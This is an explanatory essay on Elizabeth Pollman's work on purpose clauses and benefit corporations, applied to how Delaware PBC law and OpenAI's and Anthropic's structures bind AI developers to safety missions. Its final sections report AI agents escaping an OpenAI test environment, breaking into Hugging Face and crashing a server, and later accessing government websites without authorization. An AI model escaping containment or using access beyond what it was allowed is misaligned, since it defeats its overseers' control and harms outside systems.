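# Elizabeth Pollman on Benefit Corporations and Whether Corporate Form Can Bind AI Developers to Safety Missions

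## What does Elizabeth Pollman say a benefit corporation can commit a company to?

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter, the founding document it files with a state, commits it to a social purpose as well as to profit. Many American states offer the form. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, calls its version the public benefit corporation, or PBC. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, are both PBCs, and both say their mission is to make advanced AI benefit humanity. Corporate law mostly determines whether the form can hold a company to such a mission once it becomes expensive.

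Elizabeth Pollman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says a charter can turn a social aim into a legal obligation that managers cannot drop on their own, but she does not promise that the obligation will hold. She has written the history of the purpose clause, the part of the charter that matters most here, which sets out what the corporation is for. Penn Carey Law's *Faculty Awards* also lists startups and venture capital among her fields, and her article "Startup Governance" deals with the conflicts that build up in a young company over several rounds of funding.

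### Charters, directors and stockholders

Stockholders give a corporation money in exchange for shares. They elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and make the biggest decisions. Because directors look after other people's property, the law gives them fiduciary duties to act with care and to be loyal to the corporation and its stockholders rather than serve themselves. The charter takes precedence over these arrangements, the company's bylaws, and anything the company publishes about its values.

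An ordinary business corporation can state its purpose as any lawful business, and nearly all do. Lund and Pollman (2023) point out in *Corporate Purpose* that Delaware's statute does not expressly require such a company to maximize the value of its stock. Delaware's courts have pushed directors toward this in some settings, especially when control of the company is for sale, and scholars still disagree about how broadly those cases apply.

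A nonprofit corporation may earn money but has no owners to pay the surplus to. Its stated purpose protects donors and others who rely on it from the people in control. A benefit corporation combines features of nonprofit and for-profit corporations. It has stockholders, who can take profits and who elect the board, but its charter must also name a social benefit, and its directors must consider that benefit alongside the stockholders' returns.

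### How the purpose clause emptied out and came back

In *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause*, Pollman (2021) draws on the long history of purpose clauses to argue that they are not relics, though many lawyers regard them that way because most modern ones are so broad.

For most of the history of corporations, a king, pope or parliament granted each charter by a special act, for a particular activity. The charter of the monastery of Rebais, from the year 625, refers to the monks' work of prayer for the church, the king and the country. The Dutch East India Company's charter of 1602 opens with several paragraphs on the trade's importance to the prosperity of the Netherlands before granting the company exclusive sailing rights. After the American Revolution, state legislatures took over granting charters and also wrote narrow purposes into each one.

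Pollman finds that these old clauses served two functions. They coordinated people, because the charter fixed what the property was for and limited what managers could do with it even as merchants and monks came and went. They also recorded a bargain with the state, in which private organizers asked for privileges such as a monopoly, the right to charge tolls or the power to take land, and the public got a bridge or a bank in exchange.

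Both investors and the state could enforce the bargain. Investors relied on the doctrine of *ultra vires* (Latin for "beyond the powers"), under which a corporation had to stay within its stated purpose and stockholders could have its other acts voided. Drawing on work by Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler, Pollman explains that many early stockholders cared about these limits because they were local farmers and merchants who used the company's services and did not want a competitor or monopolist to take it over. The state could bring an action called *quo warranto* to revoke the charter of a corporation that abused or neglected its task. Pollman calls this "an imperfect remedy but a powerful last resort."

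The early republic was less public-spirited than it can be made to sound. Pollman says that contemporaries argued fiercely over whether corporations served the common good at all. *Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026), which cites her history, also includes the historian Eric Hilt's point that some early corporations were simply manufacturers.

The narrow clause then gradually lost support. Critics saw that legislators were trading charters for political favors, and the remedy was to let anyone incorporate on standard terms. Connecticut's act of 1837 covered manufacturing, mining, quarrying "or any other lawful business," and by 1875 such statutes tended to allow almost any lawful business. Large companies also pushed for broader purposes. The Pennsylvania Railroad, whose charter confined it to rail transport inside the state, spent years building political influence. Among other things, it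 persuaded the legislature to charter a holding company with general purposes, through which it bought lines elsewhere. Investors had changed as well. Unlike farmers who owned canal stock and wanted the canal, investors who only wanted a profit had much less reason to care which business produced it.

Companies continued to announce purposes outside the charter, through brands, philanthropy and, from the middle of the twentieth century, mission statements. The benefit corporation put the statement of purpose back in the charter. Many states use a model law drafted by B Lab, a nonprofit that promotes the form. The model law requires a "general public benefit," meaning a material positive impact on society and the environment taken as a whole. Delaware also requires the charter to identify one or more specific benefits. It defines a benefit broadly, as a positive effect or a reduction in harm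 for almost any group or interest other than stockholders in their role as stockholders.

### Why a charter outweighs a mission statement

Pollman's argument depends on how hard a promise is to undo. Management can rewrite a mission statement whenever it likes. Lund and Pollman give the example of Etsy, the online craft marketplace, which replaced a line about building "a more fulfilling and lasting world" with "keep commerce human" while making other changes to raise profits. Hobby Lobby, a family-owned chain of craft shops, is famous for its religious mission, but its seventeen-paragraph purpose clause does not mention religion. Its promise to run the business on biblical principles appears in a separate statement with no legal force.

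To change a charter, by contrast, the directors must act formally and the stockholders must agree. Corporate giving is also weaker than a charter commitment. Pollman describes it as a discretionary expense that a company can easily alter, whereas a purpose in the charter is a continuing obligation that covers how the company runs its business. In her account, social entrepreneurs therefore chose a charter clause, because they wanted a commitment credible enough for investors, employees and customers to organize themselves around.

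This claim is comparative, and she compares the charter with weak alternatives. The charter also protects the mission only from managers, who cannot quietly abandon the purpose if an amendment needs the stockholders' consent. Stockholders who have tired of the purpose are much better placed to change it, particularly if they can elect directors who agree with them.

Pollman grants that the benefit corporation statutes may be broad and vague and that companies have written clauses with the same faults. She cites a study by Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon of the most economically significant public benefit corporations, which found their purpose statements mostly "too vague and aspirational to be legally significant." She writes that it "remains to be seen" whether benefit corporations can do better.

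### Specific or flexible

The difficulty lies partly in drafting, where Pollman sees a tension throughout the history. A more specific commitment can better focus a company and makes it easier to hold directors to account, because critics can show that a decision falls outside the purpose. But the people who write a charter cannot foresee what the business will need in twenty years, and a clause narrow enough to rule out a betrayal of the purpose will also rule out sensible changes of plan, as the railroads found. A general clause leaves room to adapt but gives critics very little basis for challenging a decision.

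Lund and Pollman describe older debates that show another problem with vagueness. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle objected to the idea that managers should serve society at large, because nobody could enforce such a duty and managers would gain power. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made a similar case in 2020, arguing that directors who may weigh everyone's interests have more room to serve their own. If they are right, a loose public purpose does some harm, because it gives directors a respectable reason for nearly any choice.

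Pollman makes her argument in general terms and does not apply this trade-off to an AI company in either work. None of the ten posts under her name on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, from April 2014 to March 2025, has a title about AI developers. She did discuss AI briefly in *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, a December 2023 interview in The Regulatory Review that was mainly about startup failures and startups that set out to change the law. She said the public felt "both excitement and concern" about technologies such as AI, which raise many legal issues. The interview does not mention OpenAI or Anthropic.

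In the same interview, Pollman discussed her article *Adventure Capital* (2024), then in progress. She argued that permissive corporate law and looser securities law have left venture-backed startups largely free to design their own governance. She thought this was good for innovation but said that some startups also harm society. She wanted more systematic study of the effects on employees, customers and users, and of whether and when the law should intervene.

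Two recent papers on closely related subjects thank Pollman in their acknowledgments. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) criticize the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Weiss (2026) doubts that mission-minded outsiders can restrain a startup's founders and investors. We can't tell from the acknowledgments whether she agrees with either paper.

### Her trade-off applied to Anthropic

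Pollman therefore does not apply her analysis to Anthropic herself, though doing so is easy enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the company's mission as "developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." Suppose a charter states its public benefit in exactly those words.

Suppose the board has a new model with inconclusive safety tests, and a competitor is about to release something similar. Some directors want to go ahead. They argue that a careful company has to stay near the front of the field to have any influence over it, and that this benefits humanity in the long run. Others want to wait, and they also appeal to the long run. Both positions fit the clause. A stockholder challenging either decision would get little help from the wording, and a "long-term" benefit couldn't be proved or disproved until it was too late to matter. Pollman's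 history includes a similar phrase, "the well-being of mankind throughout the world," which the Rockefeller Foundation took as its purpose in 1913. She uses it to show how open-ended the purposes of some nonprofits had become.

The clause still has some content. Directors could hardly defend a release by saying that it made money and that nothing else counted. The clause also favors building AI. A board that came to believe the company should stop work on advanced AI for humanity's sake would have to reconcile that belief with the words "developing and maintaining."

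A hypothetical narrower clause might bar the company from releasing a model until outside evaluators have found that it gives no substantial help to anyone making a biological weapon. Stockholders and employees could see a breach of this clause, and journalists probably could too. But it would have the drawback Pollman describes. Testing methods go out of date, and the evaluators may disagree or close down. A model built for vaccine research might fail the test for reasons unrelated to danger, and the next serious risk may not involve biology. Each change to the clause would need a stockholder vote, and investors could use the occasion to ask for a looser one. A company in a hurry might also do what the Pennsylvania Railroad did and put the forbidden activity into an affiliate with a broader charter.

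As a compromise, a drafter could put a procedure in the charter, such as a published safety assessment before every major release, and leave the thresholds to a policy that the board can revise. This seems the most workable of the three options. But the hard decisions are about the thresholds, and by Pollman's reasoning, anything left out of the charter has roughly the force of a mission statement.

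### The firm's purpose and everyone's purpose

Better drafting would not settle the matter, because prevailing views about corporations also influence a company's purpose. Lund and Pollman's *The Duality of Corporate Purpose* (2023), a summary of their longer chapter, distinguishes two meanings of "corporate purpose." One is the purpose of a particular company, which its organizers can choose almost freely. The other is the purpose of corporations in general, the subject of a century of argument over whether directors should serve stockholders or a wider public. The stockholders' side had largely won by the end of the twentieth century. Lund and Pollman argue that this general view puts pressure on companies that have chosen a different purpose, because investors and directors have absorbed it. For example, stockholders of Cadbury, a beloved British confectioner for nearly two centuries,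 approved a takeover by Kraft despite wide public objection, and Kraft soon closed some of the British factories.

A special legal form for companies with a social purpose might even strengthen the general view. In *Social and Asocial Enterprise*, Pollman (2018) asks whether the benefit corporation defines other companies by contrast. One could reason that if a company must adopt a special form to pursue the public good, a company without that form must exist only for profit. For AI this would be awkward, because a developer with an ordinary charter could then treat safety as outside its responsibilities.

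Some scholars think an ordinary corporation can write a social aim into its charter, although the point is unsettled. Pollman's 2021 article shows that even the most generic purpose clause commits a company to obeying the law, because the purpose has to be *lawful*. Directors may not choose to break the law, even when doing so would be profitable, and they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring compliance. Directors of any AI developer incorporated under a law with this requirement therefore have these duties with respect to statutory safety rules, whatever the company's charter says about humanity.

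Benefit corporations remain exposed to the pressure that Lund and Pollman describe. They write that the form might help protect an unusual purpose, as might special voting shares for founders or takeover defenses. But the form changes what directors must consider, not who holds power. Under state law, only stockholders can vote, and only they can sue when directors breach their duties. A member of the public whom an AI company's safety mission is meant to protect can do neither without buying stock. Lund and Pollman conclude that lasting, enforceable commitments to anything beyond profit have "proven difficult to achieve," and they are unsure whether the law could change to allow them.

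## Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's mission in Delaware?

Pollman argues for writing a company's purpose into its charter because managers cannot then drop it on their own. But someone still has to object when they neglect it. In Delaware, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue a PBC's directors over its mission, and the judge will usually defer to the directors.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets out the state's rules for PBCs in eight short sections, 361 to 368. A PBC follows the same law as any other Delaware corporation on anything those sections don't cover.

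### What the statute asks for

The statute requires every PBC's charter to name a specific public benefit. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, that benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI," again for humanity's long-term good. The mission on Anthropic's website is nearly the same but omits the word "responsible," a difference that helps a critic only a little.

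Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. The statute does not rank these considerations or prevent directors from favoring profit most of the time.

The company must also send its stockholders a report, at least every two years, on how it has promoted the benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report covers the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The board chooses the standards, and the company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that. An AI company could bind itself more tightly, without changing its purpose clause, by promising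 to publish an annual report that measures its progress against an outside safety standard.

Many benefit corporations have ignored their reporting duties. *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Solomon, 2021) cites a count of one posted report among 697 companies in Nevada. A company of Anthropic's size is unlikely to skip a report, so the content of the reports is the bigger worry for AI developers.

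The most important provision for AI is in section 365(b), under which directors owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit. People therefore have no claim against Anthropic's directors merely as members of humanity, the company's stated beneficiary. Someone harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary law, perhaps for negligence, but cannot ask a court to make the directors honor the charter.

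### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, belongs to stockholders who individually or together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the outstanding shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

At AI valuations, 2% of a private company can be worth billions of dollars. At the valuation given in Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2% of OpenAI is worth about $25 billion. Employees with $20 million of stock each would need a group of 1,250 to hold that much.

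Anthropic came under the lower threshold of $2 million in shares when it listed on November 19, 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Two percent of that would be about $35 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. At the closing price, a plaintiff needed 20,583 shares, or about one-millionth of the company. Eight days later, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao (2026), reported in an *SEC Form 4* that he had sold shares at about $90, which would raise the number to roughly 22,200. Two hundred people with $10,000 in shares each could meet the threshold together. Before the listing, they would have needed about $30 billion in shares at the $83 offering price.

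The lower threshold allows suits by people who care about the mission for its own sake, such as employees, small investors, and advocacy groups that buy stock. It does not help anyone who owns no stock, and plaintiffs still have to prove just as much. Someone who buys stock after a disputed decision may also be unable to sue over it. In a derivative suit, where a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, Delaware generally requires the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the decision. Large institutional investors could sue more easily, but they have duties to their own clients, and Fisch and Solomon doubt that they would sue to redirect money from profits to the company's public purpose.

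Delaware tightened this section in 2020. The older text, in the Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), allowed stockholders above the threshold to bring a derivative suit. A smaller holder could argue that other kinds of suit remained open. The current text bars holders below the threshold from bringing any action, individual or derivative, to enforce the balancing duty.

### How far a court will defer

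Courts do not normally second-guess a decision by directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. This business judgment rule protects the directors of every Delaware corporation. Section 365(b) adds a version for balancing decisions by PBC directors. Such a decision satisfies a director's duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger calls this a statutory business judgment rule in *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs*.

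Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, applied the section in July 2026. It was the court's first ruling on the form, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. In early 2025 the company urgently needed cash, and two funds that already held nearly $109 million of its debt offered $20 million more. In return, they could convert the old debt into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Conversion would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Stockholders with more than half the stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote, and holders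 of nearly 30% of the stock sued.

In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) dismissed the case. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control of it must seek the best price for stockholders, a rule named after the 1986 *Revlon* decision. Cook held that PBC directors cannot have that duty, because the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. Because these plaintiffs' claims failed under section 365(b) either way, Cook did not decide whether a court could still review a sale of control more closely than usual and ask whether the directors balanced those interests reasonably.

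The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee had no conflict of interest and that they could not show gross negligence, which is the usual test for an uninformed decision and which Delaware treats as close to recklessness. They complained that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal. Cook pointed out that this concerned only the stockholders' money and not the other interests the directors had to balance. The plaintiffs later argued that no balancing had taken place, but they offered no facts to support this and had not asked to inspect the company's books and records before suing. They also could not show that the deal was one no sensible person would have approved. Cook treated that as a question of waste, which arises only if a company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave."

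The claim that the two funds had assisted a breach of duty also failed, because the directors had not legally breached any duty. An investor who pressured an AI company's board to release a model early would be protected from the same claim whenever the board's decision qualified for protection.

MPower was a promising test of a stated mission because its purpose, "Lending to Students of Low-Income Backgrounds," looked objectively measurable. Fisch and Solomon had examined the charters of 14 large or venture-backed PBCs and found no other purpose that did. But the stockholders who had standing sued over the dilution of their shares, and Cook did not need to say what would count as a failure to balance. The balancing duty therefore remains almost untested.

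### A board that delays a profitable model

The board whose new model has inconclusive safety tests might learn that a six-month delay would cost $5 billion in revenue. Its independent directors read the test results, the revenue forecast and an outside assessment of the risks to the public, and they vote to wait. If a stockholder who wanted the revenue sued, the suit would probably fail, because the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and many sensible people would make the same choice. A safety-minded stockholder would probably lose too if the same directors read the same papers and voted to release the model because the tests had found no definite danger and users would benefit.

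The board of an ordinary corporation could also delay, but it would have to defend the delay as good for stockholders in the long run. Under the rule Cook quotes, such directors may consider other people's interests "only instrumentally." This is rarely hard to argue about safety, since a disaster would be bad for the stock. A PBC's board can simply say that it waited because the model might hurt people.

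Either decision would be more vulnerable if a director had a conflict of interest, such as a large stake in a customer waiting for the model. Under section 365(c), owning stock in the PBC by itself creates a conflict only if it would do so in an ordinary company. Cook also noted that a director is not conflicted merely because an investor in the deal chose them for the board. Many of the people with the most to gain from a launch could therefore vote on it.

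The directors could also lose protection by voting without seeing the safety results, at least if the lapse amounted to gross negligence. The clearest case would be a board that never asked for the results.

Bad faith is harder to define. Cook thought a plaintiff might conceivably show it if directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the interests. But under section 365(c), a failure to balance by directors without a conflict does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let a charter free directors from paying damages and let the company cover their legal costs. A plaintiff who proved the failure might therefore win a court order but no money from the directors. For someone trying to stop a release, the order matters more, though it has to come in time. Directors who knowingly broke a safety law would be in a much weaker position.

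The charter can make these rules stricter. It can provide that a failure to balance counts as bad faith or disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. It can also contain a fixed rule, such as a ban on releasing models that outside evaluators have not cleared. Directors who ignored such a rule would breach the charter, and the business judgment rule would not excuse them. The ownership threshold applies to suits over balancing, so a stockholder below it could arguably still sue over a breach of the fixed rule.

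### Dropping the purpose

A PBC can change its public benefit, or give up PBC status entirely, by amending its charter, which requires board approval and then a stockholder vote. The statute once had a special section on these changes, which the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists under "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights." Appraisal rights let stockholders who object to a change have a court value their shares and collect that price from the company. In 2020 Delaware removed the special voting requirements, and as Fisch and Solomon explain, a simple majority of the stock is now enough to adopt or give up PBC status. Easier entry attracted at least one large company, the listed software company Veeva Systems, which converted within months.

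Stockholders cannot remove the purpose from the charter without the board, so directors who believe in it can refuse to propose the change. Fisch and Solomon add that a PBC's board should consider the purpose when it judges the company's best interests. But stockholders who want the purpose gone can elect different directors, and control can also change hands without a stockholder vote. MPower's financing agreement gave the two funds the right to appoint seven directors between them and the prospect of owning nearly 85% of the stock. Owners in that position could rewrite a charter's purpose. AI companies need a lot of outside capital, and a company that runs short of cash may have to accept similar terms.

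A charter can require a larger majority for such a change. It can also concentrate votes among people likely to defend the purpose. Anthropic, for instance, gave a company owned by its founders 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Other investors cannot form a majority without the founders, but this protects the purpose only as long as the founders want to keep it.

### How much the form changes

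Besides finding most stated purposes too vague, Fisch and Solomon compared stockholders' rights in a PBC with those in an ordinary corporation, in a chapter for a handbook that Pollman co-edited. Stockholders have the same rights in both, including the right to elect and remove directors, approve mergers, amend the charter and sue, while a PBC's other stakeholders have none of these rights. The ownership threshold makes some suits harder than they would be in an ordinary company. The share price, the threat of a takeover and executives' stock awards also push a listed PBC toward profit. Fisch and Solomon conclude that a PBC's social commitment is "only as strong as the willingness of its shareholders to prioritize social value."

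One of their main examples is Etsy. After it went public in 2015 and its results disappointed investors, the board replaced the chief executive, the company laid off 8% of its staff, and an activist investor gained a board seat. Etsy later gave up its B Corp certification, a private seal of approval for socially responsible businesses. This history is good evidence of how strong market pressure is, but Etsy was never a PBC, so it is much weaker evidence about whether a balancing duty would have helped the board resist.

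The case for the form starts with two functions that the law professor Brett McDonnell has described and Fisch and Solomon discuss. The form permits directors to weigh interests other than the stockholders', and it publicly marks the company as one that intends to do so. The permission matters more now than when Fisch and Solomon wrote in 2021, because Cook's ruling gives directors selling an AI company that is a PBC judicial support for choosing a bidder with a better safety record over one offering more money. An ordinary company's directors would take a serious legal risk by doing the same. The form adds less in everyday decisions, because the business judgment rule already protects a careful board.

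Fisch and Solomon compare PBC status, as a signal, to a nonbinding mission statement, which seems slightly harsh. A PBC has to disclose its status on its stock certificates and in every notice of a stockholder meeting, so an investor can hardly claim surprise when the company spends money on safety. Employees and customers may also take the status as a sign of what the founders intend. But since 2020 a bare majority of the stock has been enough to approve giving up the status, and people have less reason to trust a signal that is easy to withdraw. Fisch and Solomon are right about enforcement. The form puts very little pressure on directors who don't want to put safety ahead of profit, though it protects those who do.

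### Charities and attorneys general

Fisch and Solomon want PBCs to adopt measurable purposes, and they consider letting someone other than stockholders enforce them, perhaps a public official. Charities have no stockholders, so the state attorney general can already sue on the public's behalf to hold a charity's directors to its purpose. Delaware's PBC sections give the attorney general no such role. They do prohibit a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC, which closes one route by which charitable assets could escape the attorney general's supervision.

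Fisch and Solomon say attorneys general rarely use this power. They quote the legal scholar Evelyn Brody, who observed that few of these offices have the funding or the inclination to pursue charities aggressively. But an attorney general who does act does not have to meet the ownership threshold that stockholders do, which at OpenAI would be about $25 billion of stock. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general and Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company both grew out of its origins as a charity.

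## Did nonprofit control and capped profits hold OpenAI to its mission?

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a charitable nonprofit, so a public official could act to protect its mission from the start. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit has formally controlled OpenAI ever since, but its control proved fragile. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive and had to take him back within days, and a year later OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control altogether. The attorneys general of Delaware and California prevented that, and the nonprofit keeps a narrower form of control.

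### What the profit cap did

Training large models cost more than OpenAI could raise in donations, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, whose governing agreement put the mission ahead of any duty to make a profit. The subsidiary could adopt this rule because it was not a corporation. Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that a limited liability company, the form OpenAI used until 2025, can easily modify or even eliminate its managers' fiduciary duties.

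OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. An investor who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $500 million. If it would have paid $800 million, the investor would keep all of it.

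The cap determined who would get the money from an enormous success, but gave nobody a say over safety. It also left most of the usual incentives unchanged. If releasing a model early would raise the same investor's payout from $300 million to $600 million, the investor would gain $300 million with or without a cap. The cap removes the financial reason to push for more only after an investor has reached it.

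Weiss doubts that caps restrain investors much even then. Large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to technology or find customers for their own products, and a cap on returns does not limit those benefits. He adds that a cap makes investors more averse to financial risk, and so less willing to give up value today for uncertain later gains, including gains from stricter safety standards. But a cap could also discourage reckless bets, since investors gain nothing from payoffs beyond it.

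Another part of the old structure did affect control, because it reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and in principle the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all.

### The firing and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and co-founder, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board did not need investors' permission. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat, offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

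Pollman's *Startup Governance* (2019) helps explain this, though she wrote it four years earlier and the application to OpenAI is not hers. Corporate law scholars usually study either managers who neglect stockholders or large stockholders who exploit small ones. Pollman argues that startups have both kinds of conflict at once. Vertical tensions arise between a board and the executives it supervises, and horizontal tensions arise among stockholders with different terms and hopes. The same person may be a founder, a manager and a stockholder. These tensions tend to multiply as a company raises money and hires people.

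Startups often fire their founders. Pollman cites Noam Wasserman's finding that more than half of startups have replaced their founding chief executive by the third round of financing. But a startup's board usually includes representatives of its investors. OpenAI's directors were independent of the investors by design, so they had no money to offer when the staff threatened to leave.

Pollman also considers employees, whom most scholars of startups had left out. Employees often hold stock or options, and in a mature startup many want a chance to sell. When the board fired Altman, OpenAI's employees were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The firing put that sale at risk, which gave them a reason to side with Altman and the investors. Many probably also admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, and nobody can say how much each motive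 mattered.

The board had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the staff stay or easily replace Microsoft's money and computing power. This gave the staff and Microsoft informal control. Weiss argues that even directors who care only about the public may give way to such control rather than let the company fail. Giving way may even have been better for the mission, because if nearly everyone had moved to Microsoft, the work would have continued at a company with no obligation to OpenAI's mission.

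The crisis over Altman's firing showed who held power at OpenAI, but it did not test whether the board could block a dangerous release, because the board was not trying to stop a particular model. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, concluded that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

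Pollman came closest to this subject in *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2025. She wrote that AI raises new issues about designing structures that allow rapid growth "while tempering the potential dangers of technology on society," but she did not mention OpenAI.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would hold a minority stake and pursue charitable work in fields like health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, were already reviewing the company's intentions. Jennings represents nonprofits' beneficiaries under Delaware law, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies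 OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." After both officials pressed OpenAI, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and the restructuring closed on October 28, 2025.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had urged both attorneys general to block the plan, compares the three versions. The main differences are these:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
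|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None beyond a minority stake | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Limit on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Attorney general's oversight | Through the nonprofit | Almost none | Through the nonprofit and the new agreements |

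The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the cap. In return it received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this bonus rewards the Foundation for favoring speed when the public might need caution.

The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. Stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, and each share carried one vote, the removal would need about 90% of the remaining votes. Even if the removal passed, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

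OpenAI's mission is also harder to drop than that of most PBCs, where the board and holders of a bare majority of the stock can remove a purpose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's PBC to get the Foundation's written approval before changing its mission or selling the company. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a new mission or a change of control. These protections last as long as the Foundation keeps a special class of stock, which only its board can give up.

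The most unusual term in the PBC's charter replaces the balancing duty on safety and security issues. On these issues, directors must consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. If delaying a model for six months would cost $5 billion in revenue, OpenAI's board must ignore the stockholders' loss, which an ordinary PBC's board would have to take into account. The rule makes it harder for directors to argue that the mission itself needs the revenue, but they could still do so, because OpenAI has always said that it needs a great deal of money to pursue the mission.

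The Foundation's board also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can order safety measures or halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot be a PBC director. A contract gives the committee the right to approve the PBC's safety decisions. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security," so outsiders cannot tell how far this power extends.

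The weakest part of the arrangement is the overlap between the boards. When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The others supervise a company they also help run, and they must weigh its stockholders' interests on everything except safety. The agreement with California required that, within a year, one more director serve only on the Foundation's board. It also requires annual training for directors who sit on both boards, provided by the PBC's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

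The attorneys general also had the PBC adopt the OpenAI Charter, which is a statement of principles, not the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise would bind the company only if it were in the PBC's legal charter. This is almost exactly the contrast Pollman draws between a charter and a mission statement.

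### What the nonprofit did in 2026

Elon Musk, a founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned the mission.

The trial produced the best evidence so far that the safety committee matters. Kolter testified that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had delayed others by asking for more information before a final review. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he also said that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee stepped in. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety," although the committee that can stop a release belongs to the nonprofit.

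A much harder test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Around 700 agents took part. Not For Private Gain reports that on June 27 OpenAI's staff traced the agents' strange behavior to this evaluation but saw no need to stop it. The agents then crashed an internal server, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The committee is overseeing the investigation, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

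OpenAI then slowed development several times. In August it announced that it had paused some development for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) ties this partly to Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI had rated a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, OpenAI had committed to pausing at that level. The framework has the company's leaders make the decision and the committee oversee it. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization.

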